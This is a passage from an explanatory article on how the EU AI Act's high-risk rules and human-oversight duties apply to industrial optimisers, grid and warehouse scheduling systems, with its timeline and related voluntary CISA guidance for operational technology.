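A failure that destroys the reactor in an empty building falls between these cases. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but the exception in Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". A company could therefore argue that Article 6(1a) excludes an optimiser that endangers only equipment. A regulator could argue in response that an optimiser able to destroy a reactor affects safety, so the company isn't using it "solely" for other purposes.

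An optimiser that runs part of an electricity grid might decide when batteries charge and which lines carry the load, with the objective of wasting as little energy as possible. Electricity supply is a listed use, but the European Commission reads "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. Under its draft guidance, an AI system must directly protect the infrastructure to qualify, and improving only efficiency or cost is not enough. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a separate backup could prevent the harm.

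The European Commission's online examples include software that forecasts grid imbalances. Bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but the Commission does not regard the software as high-risk, because the link to harm is indirect. It does regard a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, because the system directly controls a source of accidents. Like the traffic-light system, the grid optimiser acts instead of advising. If it is also allowed to disconnect customers to prevent a collapse, it has a protective function, and the case for treating it as high-risk is fairly clear.

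If it has no such function, the draft and the new law seem to conflict. The draft leaves out an infrastructure optimiser with no protective function, but Article 6(1b) covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a grid failure can cut off a hospital's power. The legislators adopted Article 6(1b) after the Commission wrote the draft, so the final guidelines will have to reconcile the two.

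The draft also limits this listed use to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. Two companies could therefore run the same optimiser on neighbouring grids, and only the one identified as critical would have to appoint overseers under Article 26.

A warehouse scheduler can be high-risk without being a safety component. If it decides only which robot fetches which shelf, it is performance optimisation, unless a failure could send a robot into a worker. But Annex III also lists AI systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A scheduler that gives the fastest pickers the most urgent orders would fall under this entry, and the exclusion for performance optimisation would not exempt it, because that exclusion applies only to safety components.

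In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a scheduler with this purpose stays high-risk even if a manager approves every assignment. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the software into one module that rates workers and another that assigns tasks, because the Commission assesses linked modules as a whole. Once the rules apply, a shift supervisor will need to be able to override a single assignment, for instance for a picker with a sore back, which a weekly review of the scheduler's objective would not allow.

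### Can an optimiser malfunction by doing what it was told?

Suppose the plant has the cheaper gaskets, which leak at pressures below its 18-bar limit. The optimiser has accurate readings, calculates correctly and keeps the pressure within the limit, but vapour escapes and injures someone. The objective was harmful, although the optimiser followed it correctly. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", so whether the term covers this case is a matter of interpretation.

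On a narrow reading, it does not. In ordinary language, "malfunction" means failing to work as intended. The causes of failure that the Commission mentions, such as a programming error or an unexpected data format, fit this meaning. Elsewhere, the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident *or* malfunctioning that leads to serious harm, so the legislators had a wider term available but did not use it to define a safety component.

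One example in the draft, an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on farmland in order to use them efficiently, supports a broader reading. The Commission lists it among systems that may qualify because of failure or malfunction, and describes the danger as "not adequately accounting for the presence of nearby persons". A sprayer whose objective did not mention people might work exactly as designed and still fit that description. But the Commission may have had in mind a sprayer that was designed to detect people but failed to.

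The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but the broad one better fits the aim of protecting people from AI that controls dangerous equipment. The choice often does not affect whether a system is high-risk. An optimiser that can injure someone through a bad objective can usually also do so through a bad calculation, and the legal test depends on what a failure would do, even if none has happened.

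Whether only faults count matters when something else catches the optimiser's bad calculations. Suppose a separate controller in the invented plant blocks any setting above 18 bar. The original gaskets hold until 19 bar, so no miscalculation could cause a leak, and the provider concludes that the optimiser is not high-risk. After the company changes the gaskets, the optimiser can injure people without any fault in the software. If only faults count, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to it, although a competent person reviewing the objective could have prevented the injury.

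### When the rules start to apply

Articles 14 and 26 bind nobody yet. The new regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product-safety law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to listed uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure |
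| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to safety components of products such as pressure equipment; deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

Many existing optimisers may remain exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical units afterwards. Replacing an explicit solver with a learned policy would surely count as a significant change. Entering a new value of *w* in a field that the provider meant customers to fill in probably would not, even though it can change how the plant runs. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

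Manufacturers of machinery, such as warehouse robots and packaging lines, will meet the requirements for high-risk AI through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. Legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments.

The Machinery Regulation already prohibits control systems that change their own behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to keep it safe. The Commission must now add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on what these acts contain, and the Commission does not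 seem to have published a draft.

The list of provisions that the acts must reflect omits Article 26, which no longer applies directly to AI systems that are high-risk only as part of machinery. A manufacturer will therefore have to build a robot that people can oversee, but neither regulation will require the warehouse to appoint a competent person to oversee it. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law.

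Article 14 may also change for pressure equipment. Where product-safety law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit the requirements of several articles, including Article 14 but not Article 26. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

Companies also lack an agreed technical standard for oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*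 (2026) reported in May that guidance on compliance was still to come.

### Voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure

Before then, companies can consult *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but companies can also apply it to older kinds of automation.

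The agencies are more cautious than Article 14 about individual decisions. They recommend limiting AI's active control of infrastructure when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest points for human intervention based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state, but they don't ask people to approve every action. In the invented plant, the optimiser might operate without approval up to 17 bar and need an operator's approval to go higher. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

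The agencies' advice on fallbacks is more specific than the Act's requirement of a safe state. They say companies should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. Companies should also add AI failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures, and negotiate contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would help a plant engineer who has to judge an optimiser written by somebody else.

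The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They want companies to define the roles of everyone who develops, runs and maintains the system, and to log the AI's actions under its own identity. But they let each company decide which human is responsible for what.

The guidance imposes no requirements, and all action under it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. A company can still make parts of it binding on a vendor by writing them into a purchase contract.

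The guidance covers an AI system's objectives in less detail than how people monitor and replace the system. It comes closest to reviewing an objective in a fictional assessment of AI that predicts when an industrial generator needs maintenance. The goal is to detect failures 30 days ahead, and success means 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early, but a system that recommended too little maintenance could also reduce downtime and costs for months before the generator broke down. The stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners, but not the people who depend on the generator for electricity.
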